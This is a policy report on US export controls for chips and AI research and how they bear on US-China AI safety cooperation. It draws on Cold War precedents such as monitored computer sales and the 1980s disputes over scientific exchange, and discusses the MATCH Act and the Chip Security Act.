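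The Netherlands and Japan have fewer powers than Washington, as CSIS's survey of allied law shows. Neither has an equivalent of the American rule that covers foreign products made with American technology. American citizens need a licence to help make advanced chips in China, whereas Dutch and Japanese citizens didn't under the 2023 controls. Those controls also didn't ban sales to specific Chinese chipmakers. The United States usually presumed that it would refuse a licence, but Japan did not.

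Japan had seen the weakness of such controls in its own dispute with South Korea. After it began requiring export licences for certain chipmaking chemicals in 2019, Japanese companies moved some production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese rules did not apply.

American extraterritorial controls can close these gaps, but they also make allies want to take back control. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over licensing of two models of ASML's DUV lithography machines that Washington had been controlling, accepting much of the restriction but keeping the right to decide on licenses. Washington has also made concessions, letting Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC send otherwise restricted equipment to their factories in China.

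An ally can also face retaliation over an American measure. In 2025, partly under pressure from an American plan to extend the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by restricting Nexperia's exports, and the resulting shortage of simple chips stopped production at Honda factories in Mexico. The United States suspended the subsidiary rule that autumn, after China had already imposed the restrictions.

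### The MATCH Act

American legislators have proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt restrictions on chipmaking equipment similar to Washington's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. If allies didn't, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology.

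The sponsors argue partly from fairness. Senator Pete Ricketts says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the present gap in controls "puts American companies last". American companies made the same complaint about CoCom.

The restriction on repairs could matter more than the one on sales. Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron work full-time in Chinese chip factories, maintaining and calibrating machines, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Some experts think the most advanced machines would stop working within a year without these engineers. China's own lithography machines meet only about 1 per cent of its needs, so it couldn't quickly replace the foreign ones.

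The cost would fall heavily on one Dutch company, ASML, which earned 27 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to a Taiwanese news report (Yeh, 2026). American companies could also lose, because China's two main memory-chip makers rely on ASML's machines. CSIS's critique warns that disrupting these chip makers would raise prices during a severe shortage of memory for AI data centres.

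In July 2026 senators moved to include the MATCH Act and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose approval the sponsors still needed, cleared the three export-control bills for inclusion (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

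Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the MATCH Act too broad and said Congress might have to leave it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington the next day to argue against the act. The Dutch government insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies may export, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on controls through consultation. Gallego still expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

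A European official told Yeh's sources that when the EU complained, the White House described the bill as Congress's initiative. Congress's role matters for talks with Beijing. If Xi wants an assurance that American restrictions won't keep growing, as Chan suggested, Trump can't reliably give it while Congress is writing new restrictions. A president would also find it harder to loosen a control in return for a safety agreement if the control were set by law.

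### What the disputes mean for safety cooperation

Disputes with allies could hurt safety cooperation because any verified limit on AI computing power would probably need allied help. ASML and Tokyo Electron know which machines Chinese factories have and how well they run, and TSMC knows how many advanced chips it makes and for whom. Their governments would have to let inspectors use that information, and a government that had just lost a dispute over its own export policy might refuse or ask for something in return.

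The United States may also be losing the people who could negotiate such an arrangement. According to CSIS's critique, the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, reduced staff contacts with foreign governments, and lost many of its experienced negotiators.

There is little direct evidence that disputes over controls have stopped safety work, though, and governments that are furious about trade can still work together where their own security is at stake. The United States and the Soviet Union opened new talks on reducing long-range nuclear weapons on 29 June 1982, eleven days after Reagan's order on the pipeline. Britain and West Germany were also still willing to cooperate on defence after the quarrel, and accepted new American missiles in late 1983.

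Allied reluctance to cut ties with the rival can also help safety cooperation. In 1978 France proposed a conference on reducing the risk of war in Europe. It opened in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks, and the American and Soviet foreign ministers met there. In September 1986, while CoCom's no-exceptions policy was still in force, the participating countries agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and let foreign inspectors check them.

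Britain played a similar role in AI when it invited China to the first AI safety summit. The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened its chip export rules. China attended and, like the United States, signed the summit's declaration on AI risks. China also signed the joint statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

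An ally can host meetings and compare test methods with Chinese researchers when Washington won't. But no European or Japanese government can promise to restrain the most capable AI models outside China, because those models are American. In the 1980s, European governments could at least offer Moscow limits on their own troops. Beijing may also offer an ally talks or trade in return for weaker controls, which would make Washington distrust the ally's contacts with China.

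The MATCH Act's ban on servicing would also remove foreign engineers from Chinese chip factories, where their work might be useful in a safety agreement. The engineers give the allies some knowledge of how many chips China can make. Like rented computing power, their work could also continue in stages and stop if China broke a promise. Supporters of the ban can answer that every month of servicing helps China make more AI chips, and that no safety agreement is in sight yet. But once the machines have stopped and Chinese suppliers have begun to replace them, an offer to send the engineers back will be worth much less.

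## Exemptions for scientific exchange and AI safety research

When American and Chinese experts work together on AI safety, they mostly exchange knowledge, and American export rules exempt much of it. The exemption grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s between the US government and American scientists over what foreigners could hear at conferences and learn in laboratories. It works well for anything a researcher is willing to publish, but badly for methods that a developer would share with a few Chinese experts without making them public. Some of the most useful safety exchanges would involve such methods.

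### Conferences and foreign scholars in the early 1980s

In 1980 the Commerce Department demanded an export licence for an American Vacuum Society conference on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data. The society had to withdraw its invitations to several Soviet-bloc scientists, Physics Today reported in June 1981. That autumn the department warned Cornell University about an eastern European due to visit its electrical engineering department. Cornell would have to guarantee that the visitor learned nothing that wasn't already public, and would need a licence to discuss any research sponsored by government or industry. The university thought these conditions unfair and hard to enforce, so it withdrew the invitation.

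Chinese scholars attracted similar attention, even though the United States was then helping China modernise its industry. In September 1981 a State Department official, Keith Powell, wrote to the University of Minnesota about Qi Yulu, a visiting scholar in computer science. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reprints the letters. Powell suggested keeping Qi away from source code, hardware designs and all unpublished government-funded work. The university's president, Peter Magrath, replied that the campus was full of unpublished government-funded work. Powell had also asked for notice before Qi visited any research facility, which Magrath took to mean either "confining him to the student union" or contacting Washington several times a day. Powell answered that he had only wanted more information about Qi's studies. Magrath still refused to restrict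 Qi and asked the department to send any further questions in writing.

Officials had some grounds for concern. According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), they complained that the Soviet Union filled its exchange places with experienced technical people, some from closed military institutes. American scientists also described defence-related work at conferences without considering who was in the audience.

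The most notorious case came in August 1982, at an optics conference in San Diego. The night before it opened, the organisers received a telegram from the Commerce Department warning that some papers might break the export rules. The next morning Defense Department officials summoned individual speakers to a hotel room and asked who had sponsored their work and whether they had cleared their papers, according to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. One engineer recalled that nobody had asked for a withdrawal, but the thought of the penalties was enough. Officials did order one professor, Hajime Sakai, not to present two papers, and he protested that they contained information from the open literature, as Ackland and Atlas (1982) reported in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists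 Fear*.

Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, wrote in Physics Today the following February that many of the withdrawn papers later looked likely to get clearance. That month an army scientist withdrew a paper on optical fibres for missiles from a meeting in New Orleans. The other speakers in the session withdrew theirs too, and the organisers cancelled the session. In a nearby exhibition hall, Hughes Aircraft displayed a fibre system that might have suited an anti-tank missile, and the army command that had called the paper sensitive never complained about the display.

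### What the Corson panel found

Meanwhile, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had sponsored a National Academies study of the problem, which Corson chaired. His panel heard secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and six members received fuller ones. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American military technology, but concluded in its 1982 report that very little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication, according to the National Academies.

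The agencies' campus examples mostly involved visitors who strayed from their agreed field, spent a suspicious amount of time in the library or evaded limits on their travel. In one or two cases a visitor had done clearly illegal intelligence work. The panel couldn't connect any of these episodes to an improvement in a Soviet weapon.

The panel's negative finding on university leaks is weaker evidence than it may sound. The government committee studying technology losses had started work only in late 1981. To prove that a university had leaked something important, an analyst would have had to trace information from an American laboratory to a Soviet one and then into a particular weapon. The panel acknowledged that people could interpret its finding in different ways. It also reported that intelligence agencies expected Soviet collectors to turn to universities as Washington closed other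 routes, but it didn't think there was enough evidence yet to judge that forecast.

The panel classified scientific knowledge by how it spreads. Theories and news of progress spread through papers and talks, while some information is built into equipment. According to the National Academies, practical know-how mostly passes between people who work side by side for months, and it worried intelligence officials most. The distinction still makes sense for AI, where a paper may describe a training method accurately but leave out the dozens of small adjustments that made it work.

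The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is changing quickly, and engineers can soon apply new basic science.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
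4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel wanted officials to consider classifying government-funded research that would clearly lead to military products within a short time. For a small grey area of research that met all the criteria but didn't warrant classification, the government could agree with a university to keep citizens of certain countries off a funded project. It could also ask to see a manuscript when the author submitted it for publication. It would then have sixty days to seek changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. In its full recommendations in the National Academies report, the panel opposed using export rules for this research.

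AI research easily meets the speed criterion, and much of it is dual-use. Most published safety research would fail the last criterion, because Chinese laboratories now produce plenty of their own. An American company's unpublished method might meet all four criteria. The panel's reassurance about basic science applies less well to AI, because it rested partly on the long delay between a scientific result and a Soviet weapon, and an AI developer can sometimes use a new result within weeks.

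### NSDD-189

The government took three more years to settle its policy. A White House working group wrote seven drafts in early 1983, but none won full agreement. In April 1985 the Pentagon restricted about thirty papers at another optics conference and allowed some speakers to present only if foreigners stayed out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*.

On 21 September 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, excluding proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research would stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security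 required control, the government would have to classify the work, and the funding agency would have to consider whether classification was needed before awarding the money.

NSDD-189 was more liberal than the Corson panel in leaving out the panel's grey area between open and classified research. But it covered only federally funded research, and it allowed other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* criticized a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that would let the administration tighten control again. The loophole was most likely the exception for statutes, since the export control laws that officials invoked in San Diego were acts of Congress.

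The policy has lasted, and the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) still cited it two decades later. But it fits AI imperfectly because the directive was written with universities and federal laboratories in mind, whereas private companies now build the most capable models with their own money and keep much of their research proprietary.

### What the present rules exempt

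The Commerce Department's export rules contain a similar exemption that doesn't depend on federal funding. The fundamental research exclusion leaves technology or software outside the rules if it arises from fundamental research, the researchers intend to publish it, and they haven't accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. Researchers at companies and universities can both qualify under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The work can qualify even if no journal accepts it, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

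The exclusion covers a project's results but not everything used to produce them. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, warns staff that if a company lends researchers controlled software for a study, the software stays under the export rules even if they publish all their findings. A result keeps the exclusion if a sponsor checks the draft for its own confidential information or briefly delays publication to protect a patent, but loses it if a researcher or company decides to keep the result private.

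A separate exclusion covers published information. The eCFR's *Published*, the text of the rule as of August 2026, counts information as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Authors can also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or reviewers if they intend to make it public. But the exclusion doesn't apply to some encryption software or to computer files that let a machine produce gun parts. The government has made these exceptions where it considered publication dangerous enough, and it could try to do the same for some AI research. An exception for AI research might face a legal challenge, since Americans have broad constitutional rights to publish.

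The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also exempts university courses, patents and work on technical standards. The standards exemption could be useful for safety because agreeing on a common test procedure may count as standards work. The Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could develop standards with Chinese ones, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

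Whether information without an exemption needs a licence depends on what it is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

Wassenaar's control lists exempt technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. They define basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, with no specific practical aim. The American definition of fundamental research also includes applied research. Much AI safety research has a practical aim, so a British or Dutch scientist who shares it before publication might have less protection than an American one.

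Wassenaar's members have also exempted work because of its protective purpose. In 2013 they agreed to control some hacking technology, and security researchers complained that the control could stop them from reporting software flaws across borders. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose such flaws or respond to cyber incidents. A similar exemption could allow experts to warn foreign developers about a dangerous fault in an AI model.

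A laboratory in the United States can need an export licence to release controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, even if nothing leaves the country. The release counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A conversation or a look at some equipment can be a release, according to COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign nationals under this rule. Whether a licence is needed depends on the person's country, so a laboratory might need one to show something to a Chinese colleague but not to a Canadian one. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that NSDD-189 was meant to keep fundamental research free of these restrictions.

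### Four examples

Suppose an American company posts a paper on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. The paper is exempt, and so is a draft that its researchers share with a Chinese co-author while preparing it for publication. Even a Chinese company on the Entity List can read the finished paper, whether or not the findings help it build a better model. If the researchers also sent unpublished training code, they might need a licence. The rules are less clear for a conversation after a conference talk. The researchers can explain what is in the paper, but an engineer who describes how the company made the method work on its largest model could be releasing know-how that the company has chosen to keep private.

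An unpublished test for dangerous biological knowledge is harder to exempt from export controls. It might consist of several hundred questions about making a pathogen spread more easily, with correct answers and instructions for getting a model to perform its best. If the researchers intend to publish all of it, the test can qualify as fundamental research. But responsible researchers would probably withhold the answers, since they could help an attacker, and the withheld part would then fall under the export rules.

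Sharing that part with a Chinese laboratory might still not need a licence, depending on whether the answers included controlled technology for producing a listed pathogen or toxin, and whether the laboratory was on the Entity List or worked for the military. It is unclear how officials would treat a collection of public facts that are more dangerous together. Authors may therefore find it legally simpler to publish the test, which would make it available to terrorists too, than to share it in confidence with a few Chinese specialists.

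Chinese experts could join in red-teaming a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, by sending prompts over the internet and receiving only the model's answers. This would probably raise fewer licensing questions than handing over the weights, unless Washington had restricted access to that model. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

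The Chinese experts might also want the developer's internal documents or monitoring software. The fundamental research exclusion wouldn't cover controlled technology supplied for the exercise, even if the team planned to publish its results. It's also unclear whether a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard counts as controlled technology. A developer would normally keep successful attacks secret until it had fixed the model.

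A Chinese citizen at an American university usually needs no licence to take courses, read the literature or join research that the group intends to publish. At a company, the same person might see unpublished code or chip designs, and the company would need a licence to share anything that it would need a licence to send to China. If the researcher became a permanent resident, the company could share the same information without a licence.

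Know-how is the least clear part. After two years at a laboratory, a researcher knows which experiments failed and which shortcuts worked, and no licensing official could list all of that. The 2001 rules treated applying technical experience acquired in the United States to work abroad as a release.

Uncertainty about the rules can stop legal exchanges, as it did in San Diego. A company could face penalties for a mistake and may gain little from helping a Chinese developer make its model safer. The Commerce Department could help by issuing a general licence for specified kinds of safety exchange and ruling quickly on the rest. The Corson panel's sixty-day limit would be a reasonable deadline, although officials would want the power to block the sharing of a dangerous biological test, not just comment on it.

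### Which safety research rivals could share

A broad exemption is harder to justify because safety research can also make models more powerful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for areas where sharing would be relatively safe, considering whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm.

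They applied these questions to four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are agreed procedures, including rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safe they are. The table summarizes their assessment.

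| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, with some exceptions | Often avoidable | Possible, especially about hardware | Hidden flaws that let a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal risk | Avoidable by choosing the topic | Little, though countries may bend standards to their advantage |
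| Infrastructure | Possible, perhaps with small effect | Possible, but easier to notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, hidden flaws |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible through methods that draw out a model's abilities | Depends on the subject | Greater if partners get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't recommend avoiding the other two.

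Their case for verification is that confirming a claim usually reveals less than investigating a system from scratch. For example, an inspector might check whether a developer trained its model on a particular dataset without being allowed to examine everything about the training. The Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed countries to photograph each other's territory from aircraft, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners could make hidden flaws in verification tools easier to catch by developing the tools in public and rewarding outsiders who find faults.

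Verified limits could still be hard to agree on. Scientists can use a test facility that contains no secrets to develop a method for counting chips, but using that method in a military data centre would reveal much more. The seismic stations of 1986 showed that joint technical work can start before governments are willing to accept a treaty, and the same could be true of AI verification research.

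Protocols are relatively safe because the partners write down what they already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it, two details missing from the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. They also suggest common standards for protecting model weights, without either side revealing its defences. The two countries already share some concerns. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. The documents were collected in April 2024, so they don't reflect the Trump administration's policies.

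Evaluations are harder to classify because a test can contain sensitive methods. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance to find out what an attacker could do with it. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some of their models. A Chinese developer could likewise build a better technique into its own models. Tests for bias or false statements are usually less sensitive, and so is general software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect.

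Early trials of secure testing environments suggest that partners may sometimes be able to run a test while its owner keeps the questions private. If this works for powerful models, Chinese developers could have their models take the biological test without seeing the questions and answers.

The rankings are judgements rather than measurements. Bucknall and colleagues also consider the risks of cooperation in far more detail than its benefits, and the research that is safest to share may not be the most useful. For example, a common definition of an incident reveals almost nothing about how to build a better model, but it also does little to make either country's models safer.

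### Measuring capability spillover

The sharpest disagreement is over methods that directly make a model safer. RAND warns that these methods often also help developers build more capable models. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that earn higher ratings. This can make a model less harmful, but also more useful or more faithful to the Chinese Communist Party's ideology.

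RAND notes that interpretability research has occasionally inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips. Sharing some safety research could therefore weaken the chip controls. RAND also worries that safer models would encourage China to use AI in more dangerous settings, including weapons. The United States had a similar worry about giving Pakistan coded locks.

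Sheehan accepts that there can be a fine line between testing for an ability and building it, but he would still share a method that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. If a technical discussion seems too risky, he suggests that officials discuss their general approach to testing instead.

The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is hard to judge as it stands. One way to make the capability cost clearer is to convert it into time:

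time given away = doubling time × log₂(1 + capability gain)

If capability doubles every four months on some measure, sharing a method that makes a model 2 per cent more capable gives a rival about three and a half days of progress, and sharing one that makes it 30 per cent more capable gives about a month and a half. Sharing twenty of the 2 per cent methods would give a little over two months if their effects combined fully, which is more than a quarter of the eight-month American lead that McGuire estimated. The loss would be temporary if Chinese researchers were going to discover the same methods themselves.

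On these illustrative numbers, Sheehan is right about any single method with such a small spillover, but a government would need to track the total spillover across methods. RAND's caution makes more sense if AI progress speeds up, or for a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which might improve a model greatly.

Experiments could test some of these assumptions. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same data and computing power, use the safety method on only one, and compare the copies on tests of safety and general ability. They should repeat this with models of different sizes and with a tight limit on computing power, since a method that saves computing power would help China more than it would help an American company with plenty of chips.

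That comparison would miss uses that the method's inventors hadn't intended. A separate team could spend a few months trying to use the method to make models more powerful. If the method is an evaluation, the team would check how much a model's dangerous abilities improve after its developer trains it using the test. Another team could try to reinvent the method from published research alone, which would give a rough idea of how soon Chinese researchers might find it.

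The benefit also needs measuring. A higher score on a safety test matters little if the model still fails in ordinary use or if its developer responds by releasing something more dangerous. Experiments also cannot predict every insight people might later draw from interpretability research, so RAND and Sheehan would still partly disagree.

If most of the methods tested greatly improved safety but added little capability, even when a team was trying to misuse them, there would be a strong case for exempting them by name. If the gains in capability were usually large, RAND's preference for nontechnical cooperation would look wiser. The results will probably vary by method, in which case officials should license particular methods and tests rather than exempt everything that a developer calls AI safety.

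## Exporting computers under inspection

A computer is harder to license than a research method because the buyer can switch it from harmless work to military work. So the United States and its allies sometimes sold powerful computers to rivals on condition that Western staff could keep checking how the buyer used them. The practice began in 1971 with a British sale to a Soviet physics institute. American legislators now want to track exported AI chips, and inspectors would need some of the same tracking tools to check a limit on AI training.

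### The Serpukhov computers

From 1967 the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, had the world's most powerful particle accelerator, which gave protons more than twice the energy that the best American and western European machines could. Physicists needed fast computers to analyse the collisions, but the institute had only a Soviet BESM-6 and a small IBM machine that CoCom had allowed.

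The Soviets wanted a Control Data 6600, which was up to 46 times as fast as the BESM-6, according to the historian Mario Daniels in *Safeguarding Détente* (DAAD, 2024). Washington refused a licence in the summer of 1970. In November it also vetoed an offer from ICL, Britain's largest computer company, to sell two 1906A machines, each about a fifth as fast as the 6600. American officials feared that the institute would use the computers for nuclear test calculations. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British archives, explains that the United States had a say over the British machines partly because they contained American components. The British also suspected commercial motives. A year earlier, ICL's chairman had urged ministers to keep another Soviet deal secret from IBM, in case IBM lobbied Washington to delay the licences.

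Prime Minister Edward Heath took up the case with President Nixon. The State Department favoured a sale with safeguards, and the Defense Department opposed it. A panel of experts advised that secret diversion would be worth the trouble to the Soviets only if it took at least about a quarter of the computers' capacity for two years or more. Foreign scientists working at the institute would probably notice a diversion that large. The panel judged the risk low, though not zero.

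Nixon agreed in May 1971, provided Britain enforced the safeguards. He also asked Heath to support tight controls on computers at CoCom's next review. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to tell him of the decision. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kissinger called the meeting because he "at least wanted to get some political credit" for a decision already made. Dobrynin said the computer would have great symbolic significance. On 2 July Heath told Parliament that the Americans had withdrawn their objection to the sale, worth more than £5 million, and that the contract would restrict the computers to peaceful use (Hansard (1971)).

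ICL kept engineers at the institute, at a cost of £60,000 to £80,000 a year. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) turned the Serpukhov approach into general policy for large computers. For the biggest machines, the seller's staff visited and reported every month. The buyer handed records of the computer's work to the American embassy, and intelligence analysts studied them. Suppliers also limited the stock of spare parts, so that a machine would eventually break down if they stopped deliveries.

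Moscow readily accepted these terms, although it refused to let international nuclear inspectors into the country until the mid-1980s. It had few other ways to get such machines. A government that objects to inspection in principle may therefore accept it to get something it badly wants.

No one seems to have caught the Soviets breaking a safeguard agreement. Control Data told Congress this in 1977, and even the Bucy report, which opposed such sales, alluded to the clean record. But the report also noted that the seller was responsible for reporting violations. A company that reported one would have endangered its next sale, so the record is only moderate evidence that nobody cheated.

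### How small a diversion matters

The Cyber 76 that the United States refused to license in 1977 was for Moscow's weather centre. This was one of three world centres in a United Nations forecasting network, along with Washington and Melbourne, and American meteorologists expected a better computer there to give them better data. Control Data offered unusually strict safeguards. Two of its employees would live in Moscow, one of them holding the only copy of the operating software, and technicians in the United States would monitor the machine over a communications line.

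Twenty-six government experts unanimously rejected the plan. They argued that Soviet programmers could run secret jobs lasting a tenth of a second, too short to detect, which would add up over time to a militarily significant calculation. Control Data replied that even ten hours a month of such work would mean 12,000 hidden jobs a day, which would show up in the logs. The company said nuclear work for the US government took the equivalent of 450 hours on a Cyber 76. Hiding that much over a year would take about 44,000 jobs a day.

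Daniels links the change from a quarter of a computer's capacity to a tenth of a second mainly to the decline of détente. The Bucy report also objected that Soviet programmers would learn from using advanced computers, and that no safeguard could undo what they had learned. That objection matters less for AI chips, because Chinese engineers already know how to use them.

Training a large AI model is harder to hide than the calculations of the 1970s, because it keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. But the Serpukhov panel's limit would be too loose, because 2,500 H200 chips, a quarter of a 10,000-chip data centre, could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about seven weeks. Negotiators would have to choose the smallest training run they wanted to detect and design the inspections around it.

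### Weather forecasting in India and China

A decade later, Washington approved monitored sales for weather forecasting. India asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP to predict the monsoon, and in 1987 the Reagan administration agreed to a one-processor version for a centre in New Delhi. American officials worried that India might use the computer for weapons work, because it had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The terms limited the machine to weather and related farming research and required on-site monitoring.

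In November 1993 the Clinton administration approved the export of an $8 million Cray supercomputer to China's weather service, again with monitoring. It announced the decision just before Clinton's first meeting with President Jiang Zemin. Three months earlier, it had imposed sanctions on China over missile technology sent to Pakistan. Like Kissinger, Clinton's officials wanted the licence to improve relations as well as help with weather forecasting.

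Weather forecasting suits this arrangement because a forecasting centre has little to hide from a foreign engineer and runs similar calculations every day, so unusual work should stand out. But India disliked depending on American permission. In 1988 it founded a supercomputing centre, C-DAC, which in 1991 finished its first machine, the PARAM 8000, whose use no American monitored.

### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

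In January 1996 the United States began to let companies sell fairly powerful computers to Russian civilian buyers without a licence, though they still needed one to sell such machines to a nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller had to find out which kind of customer it had, and nobody from the seller or the US government stayed to watch the computer afterwards.

Russia signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests that September. Around the same time, Washington turned down requests from IBM and Hewlett-Packard to supply Russia's two weapons-design laboratories. The laboratories got American machines anyway, as Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced in January 1997. Silicon Graphics had sold four computers to one laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, and IBM machines had reached the other, Arzamas-16, through a reseller.

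Silicon Graphics said it had understood that the computers were for environmental work. An IBM spokesperson said the company had tried to recall its machines and had cut ties with the reseller, which "refused to cooperate", while Moscow insisted that the purchase was legal (Acronym Institute (1998)). In July 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting seventeen computers and paid an $8.5 million criminal fine and a $171,000 civil penalty. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and paid a $1 million fine and $182,000 in civil penalties.

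Mikhailov said the laboratories needed the computers to keep Russian warheads safe and reliable without testing them. This was plausible, since American weapons laboratories were buying far faster machines for the same purpose. But a simulation that shows how an old warhead ages can also help engineers design a new one. Serpukhov-style monitoring would not have solved this problem, because an American engineer would have had to study Russian warhead designs to tell the two uses apart, and Moscow would never have allowed that.

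The same difficulty would arise if the United States sold chips to a Chinese developer on the condition that it use them only for safety research. Much of that research involves training and modifying powerful models, so an inspector might have to examine the developer's most valuable secrets to check whether it was complying.

The buyer's government also has to be able to control its own institutions. *High-Performance Computing*, a study of how to control such machines after the Soviet collapse, warned that Russia had probably become more willing to prevent diversion but less able to do so. After the weapons-laboratory sales, Congress used the annual defence act to require American officials to check on powerful computers after delivery to countries such as Russia and China. China did not agree to such visits until June 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance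 Computers and Export Control Policy*, critics later argued that the checks and other restrictions had been ineffective.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A government can't post an engineer beside every AI chip, but the chip itself can help show where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can't be farther away than:

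maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It can't be in mainland China, which is well beyond that range. A smuggler can delay a chip's replies to make it look farther away, but can't make it look closer, because no signal can travel faster than light. A small device left in Singapore couldn't relay the server's request to a chip in China, because the detour would take too long.

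The method has gaps. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so every approved data centre needs servers nearby. Timing is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 4-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which country the chip was in. If smugglers extracted the chip's secret key, they could use a copy to reply from the approved data centre while the real chip worked elsewhere. If the chip stops replying, officials know that something is wrong but not where the chip is.

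### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials reliably check whether a chip has been diverted, as far as the techniques available at the time make this practicable. The requirement apparently would not cover chips already installed abroad unless they were moved again.

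Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including the timing check, inspections of the data centre, and company statements about where its chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These differ a lot in strength, since a company that smuggles chips will also sign a false statement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. If a data centre knows when the inspectors are coming, it can borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

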